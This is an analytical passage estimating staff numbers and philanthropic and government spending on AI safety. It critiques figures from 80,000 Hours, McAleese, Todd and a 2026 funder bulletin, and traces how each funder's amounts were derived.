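Staff counts also depend on who is included. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile, Hilton estimated that about 300 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 100 to 1,500. The figure came from AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in the field, which could omit some people and list others twice. Hilton excluded people still training for the work and staff at organisations like 80,000 Hours that support it indirectly.

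That first estimate took three or four hours. Hilton then spent about two days on a better one, and in December 2022 the profile's figure rose to about 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000. As Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, explained, the new figure combined three estimates of full-time equivalents, in which two people working half time count as one:

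| Starting point | Technical safety | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) |
| Leech's model, adapted | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) |
| McAleese's 2022 count, adapted | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The last row gives the geometric mean of the others, calculated by multiplying the three numbers and taking the cube root. One high estimate raises a geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. The two results add up to 419, which Hilton evidently rounded to 400. Ordinary averages would have added up to 458.

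The rise from 300 to 400 is therefore not evidence of growth, and Hilton described it as an improved estimate. McAleese also estimated about 400 people in 2022, but this is weak confirmation because Hilton used McAleese's count as one of three inputs. The narrower interval deserves some caution too, because all three methods cover many of the same organisations and could share the same mistakes.

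Hilton also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Including them would triple the total. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the count, but an estimate of what the field costs has to cover the pay of office managers as well as researchers.

McAleese counted again in 2025 and found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical safety and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed organisations using web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. The technical list has 620 people at 68 active organisations, and the other list has 489 people at 45.

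Between McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts, the technical group doubled and the non-technical group grew fivefold. Some of the non-technical increase comes from counting more broadly. McAleese counted 4 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A researcher at the centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, which would reduce the 2025 figure to about 6. The 2025 list also includes broader organisations that the 2022 list did not, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

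Some errors also make McAleese's count too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were missing. The researcher added that people can work full time on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the label. However, the technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

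80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* quotes the figure of 1,100 but suggests it may be too low, because it covers only organisations that explicitly present their work as AI safety. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them on systems that seek power. Judging from knowledge of the organisations involved, Todd also thought that thousands of people were working on misalignment. Todd said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions), but these were still unpublished. Without a list of names behind the larger figures, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from people left out of the 1,100 and how much from a broader definition.

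### From staff to dollars

McAleese did not convert the 2025 count into money, so the arithmetic here is the author's own. If each person costs between $200,000 and $400,000 a year, the field costs:

1,100 × $200,000 = $220 million

1,100 × $400,000 = $440 million

Those costs correspond to salaries of $100,000 to $200,000 under McAleese's factor of two. Farquhar's figures for MIRI give some support for the cost range. MIRI had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million in 2016, or $250,000 per researcher, though wages and prices have risen since then.

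The result is two to four times McAleese's grant total for 2024, but it measures what the work costs, and philanthropists pay for only part of that. About 110 of the people on McAleese's lists work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. About 135 more work for government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, including the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. These two groups make up 22 percent of the count, and excluding them lowers the result to about $170 million to $340 million.

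Even that is too high for a philanthropic total. The remaining 855 people include staff at startups, which have investors and customers, and university researchers whose salaries may come from tuition fees or government grants. Excluding them would require knowing who funds each position, and the staff lists don't include that.

At the same costs per person, the grant total of $111.2 million would pay for only about 280 to 560 of the 855 people. Startups and universities could employ many of the others, and donors missing from the grant records may fund some. The grant total and the headcount also describe different years, and the field was growing. The check therefore makes it plausible that the grant total is too low, but doesn't show by how much.

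The range of $220 million to $440 million also understates the uncertainty, because it uses a range of costs per person but a single headcount. At the same costs, Hilton's interval for 2022, 200 to 1,000 people, gives $40 million to $400 million. If "a few thousand" means 3,000 people, the total is $600 million to $1.2 billion. The $1 billion in 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide falls within that range, but it is hardly independent support, since the larger headcount also comes from 80,000 Hours.

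## Career-advice figures and scaling up from the largest funder

80,000 Hours has published at least three estimates of yearly spending on AI safety: about $40 million for 2019, about $50 million for 2020 and about $1 billion in its 2026 career guide. Its writers defined the field differently each time, so the apparent growth of a quarter in one year and then twentyfold in about six may partly reflect the changing definitions. Only the first figure comes with a detailed explanation.

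### How Todd reached $40 million

In the 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd estimated that effective altruist donors gave about $416 million in 2019, with about 10 percent going to AI. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. To smooth out multi-year grants, Todd averaged the foundation's grants to each cause over 2017 to 2019. After some minor adjustments, this came to about $260 million a year across all causes.

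Todd had much less data on other donors to long-term causes and to effective altruism itself. Todd guessed that they gave $30 million a year, after roughly adding up the known medium-sized donors and rounding up a bit. The split of this money among causes was based on Todd's impression and wasn't published. The five causes that could have received it, including AI and biosecurity, add up to about $120 million. If AI got a proportional share, about $10 million of its $40 million came from other donors and $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

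Grant records suggest a slightly different split. The yearly series behind McAleese's chart averages $37.1 million for 2017 to 2019, most of it from Open Philanthropy. Adding $10 million from other donors would give $47 million. Todd probably assigned AI a smaller part of the $30 million, or counted some of Open Philanthropy's grants under another cause. The difference is small for an estimate this rough.

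The choice of years matters more. Here is the same series averaged over different three-year periods:

| Period | Average per year |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | $18.0 million |
| 2017 to 2019 | $37.1 million |
| 2018 to 2020 | $29.2 million |
| 2019 to 2021 | $58.1 million |

Moving Todd's period forward by one year lowers the average by a fifth, and moving it forward by another year doubles it. Much of this variation comes from the $55 million grant to CSET. A three-year average that includes 2019 counts a third of that grant, or $18.3 million, as yearly spending, compared with $11 million if the grant is spread over its full five years. Averaging was sensible, but the period was too short for a grant of that length.

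Todd also left out donors who don't explicitly give as effective altruists, even the Gates Foundation, but called this "a very vague boundary". Including them might have added billions of dollars for global health, pandemic prevention and climate change. The rule probably removed much less AI funding, but it would exclude the Hewlett Foundation's $2 million grant to CSET while counting Open Philanthropy's much larger grant to the same centre.

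### The $50 million for 2020

Hilton's 2022 profile uses a dollar figure to argue that the problem is neglected. According to the summary Hilton published that August, people spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing the worst risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable. The summary gives no calculation for the $50 million. The sentence containing that figure has two notes, but the summary prints only one, which is about spending on capabilities.

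In that note, Hilton started from DeepMind's expenses, which were about £1 billion in 2020, and guessed that the company accounted for a tenth of the world's spending on AI capabilities. That would put the world total at about £10 billion. Hilton's full range was $1 billion to $340 billion, and the upper end was the revenue of the whole AI sector in 2021. Hilton wrote that even $1 billion would be around 100 times what people spent on reducing the risks.

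But $1 billion is only 20 times $50 million. A ratio of 100 implies that safety spending was about $10 million, which is the bottom of Ord's range for 2020 and close to Farquhar's forecast for 2017. This could be a slip or an old ratio that nobody updated. Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* quotes the phrase "over 100 times as much" from an earlier 80,000 Hours discussion of how neglected AI risk was.

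The $50 million is also hard to reproduce from grant records. McAleese's series gives $19.6 million for 2020, or $30.6 million if the largest multi-year grants are spread over their terms. Todd's method, moved forward by a year, gives $29.2 million before adding other donors. Donors outside the four funds in the series would have had to give about $20 million for the total to reach $50 million. Hilton may have taken the top of Ord's range, or raised Todd's $40 million to allow for growth. A figure reached either way would be adequate for a contrast with billions of dollars, but it would not be a measurement of 2020 funding.

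The profile also kept this figure after other numbers in it had changed. In a later version, excerpted on OpenAI's community forum, Hilton used the December 2022 estimate of 400 staff. The first version had given the organisation's guess of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, around 10 percent, but the later one gave Hilton's personal estimate of around 1 percent. The spending figure was still $50 million for 2020, although by then the funds in McAleese's series had announced $118.7 million in grants for 2022.

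The profile states the year, so the sentence was as accurate as before. But a reader in 2023 could easily have mistaken the 2020 figure for the field's current spending.

### Staff numbers, then $1 billion

In its 2025 profile on power-seeking AI, 80,000 Hours compared numbers of people instead of amounts of money to argue that the problem is neglected. It compared its estimate of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation. Counting people avoids the question of which year a grant belongs to, but still requires deciding whom to count. Headcounts are also a poor measure of budgets, since an AI researcher and a park ranger can cost very different amounts.

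The 2026 guide returned to dollars, with a chart of yearly spending on four problems:

| Problem | Figure in the chart |
|---|---|
| US welfare | $1.7 trillion |
| Climate change | $100 billion |
| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion |
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion |

In a footnote to the chart, 80,000 Hours describes the last three amounts as order-of-magnitude estimates, accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. They cover government and grant funding, which for climate change leaves out more than $1 trillion of other finance. For pandemics and AI, 80,000 Hours used upper estimates and acknowledged that one could argue the true amounts are "a lot lower". The $1 billion is therefore a rough ceiling. It includes government funding as well as philanthropy, but it covers only alignment and control, which are part of what AI safety donors pay for.

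The guide gives some of its working for pandemics, where the total depends heavily on which spending is counted. The world spent about $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, of which philanthropists provided $1 billion. Most of the $130 billion would do little against a new engineered disease. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity expert, weighted the spending by relevance and got $1 billion to $10 billion. The chart uses the top of his range. According to the guide, probably less than $100 million goes to the work that seems most effective against the worst cases. The guide gives no similar working for AI, so readers can't tell how much of its $1 billion AI figure is government money or how far the figure exceeds a best guess.

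The same guide estimates that about 1,000 people work in alignment and control, which allows a rough check of the $1 billion figure. That figure implies $1 million per person. At the $200,000 to $400,000 per person used earlier to convert staff into dollars, the total would be $200 million to $400 million. The gap is wider still because some of these people work for AI companies, whose spending the chart excludes. Large computing costs could narrow it, as could government programmes that employ people outside the count. Still, the check suggests that $1 billion is well above what the work costs, as you would expect from an upper estimate. In the 2022 profile, $50 million and 300 people imply about $170,000 per person. The dollar figure is from 2020 and the staff count from 2022, but this can't explain a sixfold difference.

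Todd also republished the chapter on Substack as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, describing it as an adaptation of a chapter from Todd's book. Matching funding estimates in the guide, the book and the newsletter are therefore repeats of a single set of estimates.

### Scaling up from the largest funder

Someone who wants a total without collecting every grant or budget can start with the largest funder and scale up:

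total = largest funder's spending ÷ largest funder's share of the total

If a foundation gives $60 million and provides 60 percent of all funding, the total is $100 million. This method is appealing for estimating AI safety funding because Open Philanthropy is much larger than the other funders and publishes most of its grants. But calculating its share exactly requires the total that one is trying to estimate, so in practice the share has to come from another year or from a list that leaves some donors out.

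Todd didn't scale up to get the $40 million for AI, because the 2021 article added a separate guess for other donors. But the article used similar reasoning for animal welfare. Donors had given about $9 million to a fund for animal welfare and $11.6 million to two funds for long-term causes and effective altruism. If the same ratio held among all donors apart from Open Philanthropy, the $30 million guess for long-term causes and effective altruism implied about $23 million for animals:

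$30 million × 9 ÷ 11.6 = $23 million

Todd then checked the $23 million against an estimate from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities, that it influenced about $11 million of donations in a year. That was roughly half of the $23 million, which Todd thought was plausible. But the result depended on the original guess of $30 million. If the guess had been $20 million, the same ratio would have given $15.5 million.

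Suppose the largest funder spends $400 million in a year. The next table applies four shares to that amount to show how much the share matters for AI. The first comes from Todd's estimate of $120 million for long-term causes and effective altruism, minus $30 million from other donors, so it covers more than AI. The other three come from McAleese's counts.

| Source of the share | Largest funder | All funders counted | Share | Total implied by $400 million |
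|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2019 | $90 million | $120 million | 75% | $533 million |
| McAleese, 2015 to mid-2023 | $307 million | $376.7 million | 81% | $491 million |
| McAleese, 2022 | $73 million | $117 million | 62% | $641 million |
| McAleese, 2023 | $46 million | $80.3 million | 57% | $698 million |

Scaling up from the same $400 million gives a total from about $490 million to $700 million, depending on the share of funding assumed to come from Open Philanthropy. For 2024, Open Philanthropy and SFF together provided 69 percent of McAleese's total. Open Philanthropy's own share was lower, so dividing $400 million by it would give a total above $579 million.

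Dividing the largest funder's spending by its share of the total gives no new estimate if that share comes from the same year's data. If $400 million of the roughly $540 million in the 2025 digest of funders came from the largest funder, its share would be 74 percent, and dividing $400 million by 74 percent would only return the $540 million already in the table.

The estimated total is also more sensitive to changes in the share when the share is small. Raising the share from 75 to 76 percent lowers the total by $7 million, while raising it from 57 to 58 percent lowers it by $12 million. At 20 percent, one more point would lower a $2 billion total by $95 million. Scaling up therefore becomes less reliable as other donors enter a field dominated by one.

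### Why the share keeps changing

The share given by the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, can fall even if its own giving stays the same, because other funders may give more. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking, much of it for AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had gone up.

Open Philanthropy's share can depend heavily on a few other donors, as it did over the next two years. In 2023 the FTX Future Fund's $32 million was gone, but SFF's giving rose from $7 million to about $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's share fell slightly, from 62 to 57 percent. If SFF had given $7 million again, the share would have risen to 80 percent.

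Dividing Open Philanthropy's $46 million for 2023 by its 2022 share of total funding gives about $74 million, 8 percent below the $80.3 million that McAleese counted. Using its share from Todd's 2019 estimates gives $61 million, which is 24 percent too low. An 8 percent error would be excellent for this field, but it makes the method look better than it probably is, because it depended on one cryptocurrency donor replacing another at almost the right moment.

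The share also depends on which donors the compiler included. In McAleese's series, Open Philanthropy's share for 2015 is 100 percent, but adding Elon Musk's $10 million gift from that year lowers it to 11 percent. Leaving out donors always makes the share too high and the scaled-up total too low, so scaling up can't correct for donors missing from the list used to calculate the share.

Even within one article, Open Philanthropy's share of funding varies by category. It gave about $260 million of the $416 million that Todd estimated for all causes, or 63 percent, compared with 75 percent for long-term causes and effective altruism. Scaling up Open Philanthropy's AI grants using the 63 percent share would give a total about a fifth higher than using the 75 percent share.

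The formula also misleads when the largest funder has an unusual year, because it scales everyone else's giving by the same proportion. With a share of 75 percent, Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant to CSET adds $73 million to the estimated total for 2019. The extra $18 million would have to come from other donors, who did not give that much more just because Open Philanthropy had made a large grant. In a quiet year, the estimate comes out too low. The grant series has only $4.3 million for 2018, which would scale up to at most $5.7 million. Farquhar had forecast $8.4 million of spending outside the companies for 2017, and there is no sign that the field then shrank by a third.

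Averaging the funder's grants over several years before scaling up would reduce this error. Todd's approach of adding a separate estimate for other donors seems better still, because an unusually large grant doesn't change the estimate for everyone else. However, someone must make a new guess about the other donors each year, and such a guess can be very rough, as with the $30 million in Todd's article.

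The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the largest funder's giving from a headline total. If philanthropists alone provided $1 billion a year, and the largest funder's share were between 57 and 75 percent, that funder would have to give between $570 million and $750 million a year for AI safety. The 2026 guide's $1 billion doesn't imply grants that large, because it includes government money and is an upper estimate. But anyone who quotes the $1 billion as philanthropy implies that the largest funder gives roughly that much.

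### When an order of magnitude is enough

80,000 Hours can reasonably defend publishing such rough numbers because ranking the world's problems may not require better ones. According to a footnote in the guide, if scale, neglectedness and solvability can each vary by a factor of 100, problems could differ by a factor of up to a million. The real differences should be smaller, since the largest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. Even so, a twofold error in a funding estimate would rarely move a problem far in the ranking.

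Larger errors matter more, and the guide's own reasoning shows by how much. It supposes that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources brings about the same amount of progress. One more dollar then does half as much good in a field that already has twice the money. On that assumption, if AI risk and global health were equal in scale but AI risk received 1 percent of the resources, extra work on AI would be about 100 times as effective. Replacing $1 billion with McAleese's $111.2 million would make extra work on AI look nine times more valuable again. (Todd's actual estimate of the advantage, also about 100 times, tries to allow for the greater scale of AI risk and for its being harder to reduce.)

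The $1 billion figure is acceptable in the guide mainly because overstating the funding makes AI look less neglected, which works against the guide's conclusion. If AI is still near the top of the list at $1 billion, it would be there at $100 million too. This reasoning fails when someone uses the figure to argue that the field already has plenty of money, because an upper estimate favours that conclusion.

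In a 2021 article, Todd added the value of people's work to the funding, using a guess of $100,000 per person a year, and found that AI received 13 percent of effective altruism's combined resources. People surveyed at a 2020 meeting, many of them from organisations focused on the long-term future, thought it should receive 28 percent. With everything else unchanged, AI would have reached 28 percent only if its funding had been about $178 million, more than four times Todd's estimate. The value of the work was even less certain than the funding, and Todd warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But AI's share would be 10 percent at $10,000 per person and 17 percent at $1 million, both still below the preferred 28 percent.

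Errors in the spending estimate matter even less for arguments based on Charles Jones's analysis. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude) uses his analysis to conclude that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world did in 2024. If actual spending were $1 billion, the multiple would still be about 300 to 1,500.

Rounded funding figures are too rough for comparing problems that rank close together. The 2026 guide names loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the three most pressing problems, and calls them nearly tied. In its chart, pandemics get ten times as much money as AI alignment and control. At the bottom of Lewis's range, pandemics would get $1 billion, the same as AI. If you count only the most effective pandemic work, at under $100 million, and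 use McAleese's total for AI, AI gets slightly more. A reader therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two problems is more neglected.

They can't show recent growth either, since McAleese's totals for 2023 and 2024 both round to $100 million.

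## Totals built from funders' own disclosures and plans

Another kind of total comes from adding up the giving that funders report in annual letters, blog posts and job advertisements. It can include money that no public list shows and cover a year that isn't over yet. The main example is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the digest whose rows total roughly $540–555 million for 2025. It appeared on the EA Forum in summer 2026, for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking. Manifund, a website where donors fund publicly posted projects, hosts a version that the compiler keeps updating.

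The compiler describes many of the amounts as best guesses from public information. But nearly all of them have a source note, so a reader can check the total row by row.

### The two columns

The table shows the bulletin's amounts in millions of dollars, as they stood in the summer and on 1 November 2026. The bulletin doesn't give a grand total, so the author calculated the one in the last row.

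| Funder | 2025, summer version | 2025, November version | Expected 2026, summer version | Expected 2026, November version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund | not listed | blank | not listed | 100 |
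| SFF | 35 | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme | 0 | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 10, year unclear | 15 | see 2025 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund, a German fund | not listed | blank | not listed | 10 |
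| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| LTFF and its successor | 3, year unclear | 1.2 | see 2025 | 4 |
| Sum | 541, or 554 with the unclear entries | 566 | 1,780 | 1,852 |

The summer version had only one amount each for AISTOF and the LTFF, and each could be for 2025 or 2026. If both are for 2026, the expected total for that year is $1,793 million, still about $1.8 billion.

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the November sum for 2025. A 10 percent error in its figure would be $41 million, more than AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the LTFF gave combined.

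The expected total for 2026 rose by only 4 percent between the two versions, but the estimates for several funders changed a lot. The compiler cut the estimate for Longview by $150 million and added $100 million for Astralis, which the earlier version hadn't listed.

### What the 2025 amounts cover

The Coefficient Giving row is itself a count of grant records. The compiler added up the public lists of two of Coefficient Giving's funds, which show $324.3 million for Navigating Transformative AI and $85 million for GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes the first fund's concerns as misuse, loss of control and drastic societal change. The second fund's name doesn't restrict it to AI, but the bulletin counts all of it. Without it, the 2025 sum would fall to $481 million.

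Coefficient Giving has published two narrower figures for the same year. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants, according to the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and supporting them).

The public list probably leaves out some of the Navigating Transformative AI fund's grants. It has 189 for 2025, fewer than the technical team alone says it made. The compiler also noticed that $351 million is more than the list shows for the whole fund, but some of the fieldbuilding money could have come from the other fund.

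The letter also reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. That total covers all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and is easy to confuse with the $1 billion it expects to give for AI in 2026.

Longview's $60 million has a weaker basis. Most of the money it reports belongs to the donors it advises. An employee wrote in a post that Longview had directed over $60 million in 2025, but the figure in a job advertisement from August 2026 was over $75 million. The compiler kept the lower figure because the higher one covered all of Longview's giving. However, the employee's figure also seems to cover all of it, and was published before the year ended.

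Longview also works on nuclear weapons. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it had six AI grantmakers and four nuclear grantmakers going into 2026. If the money had been split in the same proportion, AI would have received $45 million of the $75 million. The actual split could be quite different, since one large donor can affect it more than several grantmakers do.

The only Longview fund with published figures for AI is much smaller. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Counting donations received instead of grants made would give a total 80 percent higher. Longview offers the detailed report on those grants to people considering donations of more than $100,000.

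The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) figure is easier to check. SFF recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants in 2025, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million as the amount it expected to distribute. Both totals cover every cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the recipients using their websites and attributed 86 percent of the money to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The AI share is therefore about $30 million, $5 million less than the figure in the bulletin.

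Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list consists of recommendations. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that Jaan Tallinn might not finalise some of them as grants.

The compiler used the EA Forum wiki entry *Macroscopic Ventures* for Macroscopic, which lists around $30 million in grants for 2025. The entry doesn't break that total down by cause, and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare. The $10 million figure for Schmidt Sciences is narrower, because it covers a programme of 27 AI safety research projects and excludes the foundation's larger spending on other AI research.

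The bulletin's figure of zero for the OpenAI Foundation depends on what counts as AI safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025. Counting them as AI safety would raise the bulletin's total by 7 percent. The compiler was probably right to leave them out, since the foundation's main programme that year was a $50 million fund for community nonprofits.

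Astralis's entry for 2025 is blank, so it adds nothing to the sum. But Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and it probably deployed some of that in 2025.

### Where the 2026 amounts come from

The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving comes from a recruitment post, Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Muehlhauser, one of the managing directors of its AI fund, wrote in May that Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and that dozens of other donors it advises would add to that. He had a reason to make the job sound important because he was recruiting, but he was in a good position to know the budget.

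The forecast was also new. In March, the chief executive had warned in a letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding existing ones. By September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with biosecurity counted separately. If it had given $409 million again, the November sum for 2026 would be about $1.26 billion instead of $1.85 billion.

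Longview's original $350 million was a projection from part of a year. The cumulative total on its website had risen from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June, and the compiler doubled the increase:

($266 million − $89 million) × 2 = $354 million

Doubling assumes that donors give as much in the second half of the year as in the first. The starting point of $89 million also can't include everything Longview moved up to the end of 2025. Longview had moved more than $55 million by late 2023 and moved more than $60 million in 2025, which adds up to over $115 million.

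Perhaps the website hadn't yet added the 2025 money. If so, $60 million to $75 million of the increase belongs to 2025, leaving $102 million to $117 million for the first half of 2026. Doubling that for the full year gives $204 million to $234 million. The website's total may also have had a different scope, but the first explanation fits the $200 million target for 2026 that the compiler later found in Longview's hiring materials, which the November version of the bulletin uses. Longview has since taken the page down, and its website no longer gives a target.

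The compiler inferred the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a plan that covers several causes. In June 2026, the foundation said that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants and planned to invest more than $1 billion across its programmes over the next year. The compiler doesn't explain how this led to $250 million, which is a quarter of $1 billion and also close to twice $130 million.

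Either calculation could be far off. AI resilience is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes, and it covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. In October, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits working in areas such as local journalism and the arts. That work isn't normally considered AI safety, but the money counts towards the foundation's overall giving.

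Two other large entries probably overstate grants. The bulletin lists $100 million for Macroscopic Ventures. *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, gives "up to $100M annually in grants and investments" across AI, other long-term risks and animal welfare. The bulletin's figure is therefore a maximum for several causes, and some of it may buy shares, as Macroscopic has previously invested in AI companies, including Anthropic.

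Astralis's $100 million comes from a job advertisement, which said the foundation had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. "Mobilised" could mean raised from donors. The advertisement also gave a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, which suggests that grants in 2026 will be lower.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced that it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds. The summer figure of $30 million for SFF was the midpoint of that range. The actual total was more than twice as much.

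The compiler also scaled up the smaller programmes' grants from the first ten months to a full year. Manifund's $7.05 million by 1 November becomes about $8.5 million, and BlueDot's $9.14 million becomes $11 million. This method works less well for BlueDot because it only launched its larger grants in May. BlueDot gave $1.18 million in the second half of October, and at that pace it would end the year with over $13 million. But its larger grants hadn't increased in the two weeks before that, so the faster pace may not last.

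The GTR fund's $10 million, by contrast, is probably too high for 2026. Its founder, the investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years, and the compiler entered roughly one year's worth. But the fund launched in mid-September, so at an even pace it would give only about $3 million before the end of the year.

The $40 million figure for AISTOF comes from private communications, which readers can't check. The estimate for the same fund in Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, is $25 million.

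### Which plans have become grants

By November, some funders had announced their 2026 grants and others had published almost nothing:

| Funder | Expected for 2026 | Public by 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | $286.9 million in the two funds' lists; at least $240 million in other announced grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No list of AI resilience grants |
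| Longview | $200 million | No yearly list |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | No total |
| Astralis | $100 million | More than $60 million mobilised by August |
| SFF | $64 million | $63.13 million recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | First round apparently decided, no list or total |
| AISTOF | $40 million | $2.77 million given through Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | No recipients from its three 2026 calls |
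| BlueDot | $11 million | $9.14 million |
| GTR fund | $10 million | No total |
| Manifund | $8 million | $7.05 million |
| LTFF and its successor | $4 million | $0.69 million |

Grants that funders had listed or announced add up to about $607 million, a third of the expected total. (This leaves out AISTOF's $2.77 million, which is already in Manifund's figure, and the money Astralis had mobilised.) Most of the rest is money that funders had yet to give, or had given without publishing the details.

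An unfinished list of grants can greatly understate a funder's giving. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, but scaling up the two funds' $286.9 million from ten months to twelve gives only $344 million for all of 2026, which would mean that its AI giving had fallen since 2025. The public database didn't include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also left out a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute.

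Several of these commitments will pay for work after 2026. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, is receiving $68 million over three. Together, the two grants add at least $138 million to the 2026 commitments, but only about $58 million a year if spread evenly over their terms. Coefficient Giving made most of its largest grants for catastrophic risks in 2026, so its total for that year could look unusually high in a list of awards, much as its 2019 total did because of CSET.

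SFF's plan changed more than any other before it became a list of grants. SFF recommended $63.13 million in its main round, more than double the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. The growth since 2025 came entirely from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures, who is providing $29.03 million. Tallinn is providing $34.1 million, about the same as the year before.

Those figures may change again. SFF reduced the round's total by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it, and withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. It hadn't yet announced three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, worth $6 million to $12 million in total. Adding them to SFF's row would make the fund's total more complete but the AI safety total less accurate.

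It is unclear how many of the OpenAI Foundation's grants concern AI safety. According to the bulletin, Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. The foundation's $1 billion goal counts approved agreements. The AI resilience row would be $120 million too high if that programme ended the year with only the $130 million mentioned in June.

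Schmidt Sciences had planned to choose recipients for two of its 2026 calls over the summer, but hadn't announced any by November. Another 21 projects seem to have received awards early in 2026, but their total value hasn't been published. The $20 million in the bulletin is therefore still an estimate, though some of the money has probably been paid.

### Money in more than one row

The compiler warns that some funding appears in more than one row, but doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. The traceable amounts support that judgment.

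For 2025, the clearest example of money that could be counted twice is the $1.75 million in grants that AISTOF made through Manifund. That is 30 percent of Manifund's row but only 0.3 percent of the year's total. In 2025, Coefficient Giving also awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot's own grants were negligible that year, so none of this award appears twice in the 2025 column. But if BlueDot grants some of it to others in 2026, adding the two years together would count that portion twice.

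For 2026, the possible overlaps are larger:

- AISTOF gave $2.77 million through Manifund.
- The LTFF, which closed in August, is putting about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Its row seems to include that money too.
- Up to $11 million of BlueDot's grants could come from Coefficient Giving.
- Moskovitz is giving $29 million through SFF and planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone round. This is counted twice only if the $1 billion expected from Good Ventures includes it.

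If all of this is double counting, the expected total is overstated by about $50 million, or less than 3 percent. Uncertainty about Longview or the OpenAI Foundation affects the total more.

A transfer between two funders doesn't always cause double counting. Open Philanthropy gave Longview about $16 million in general support in October 2024. If Longview spent that money on its own staff and offices, it isn't part of what Longview directed to other organisations and doesn't need to be subtracted from the two funders' combined total.

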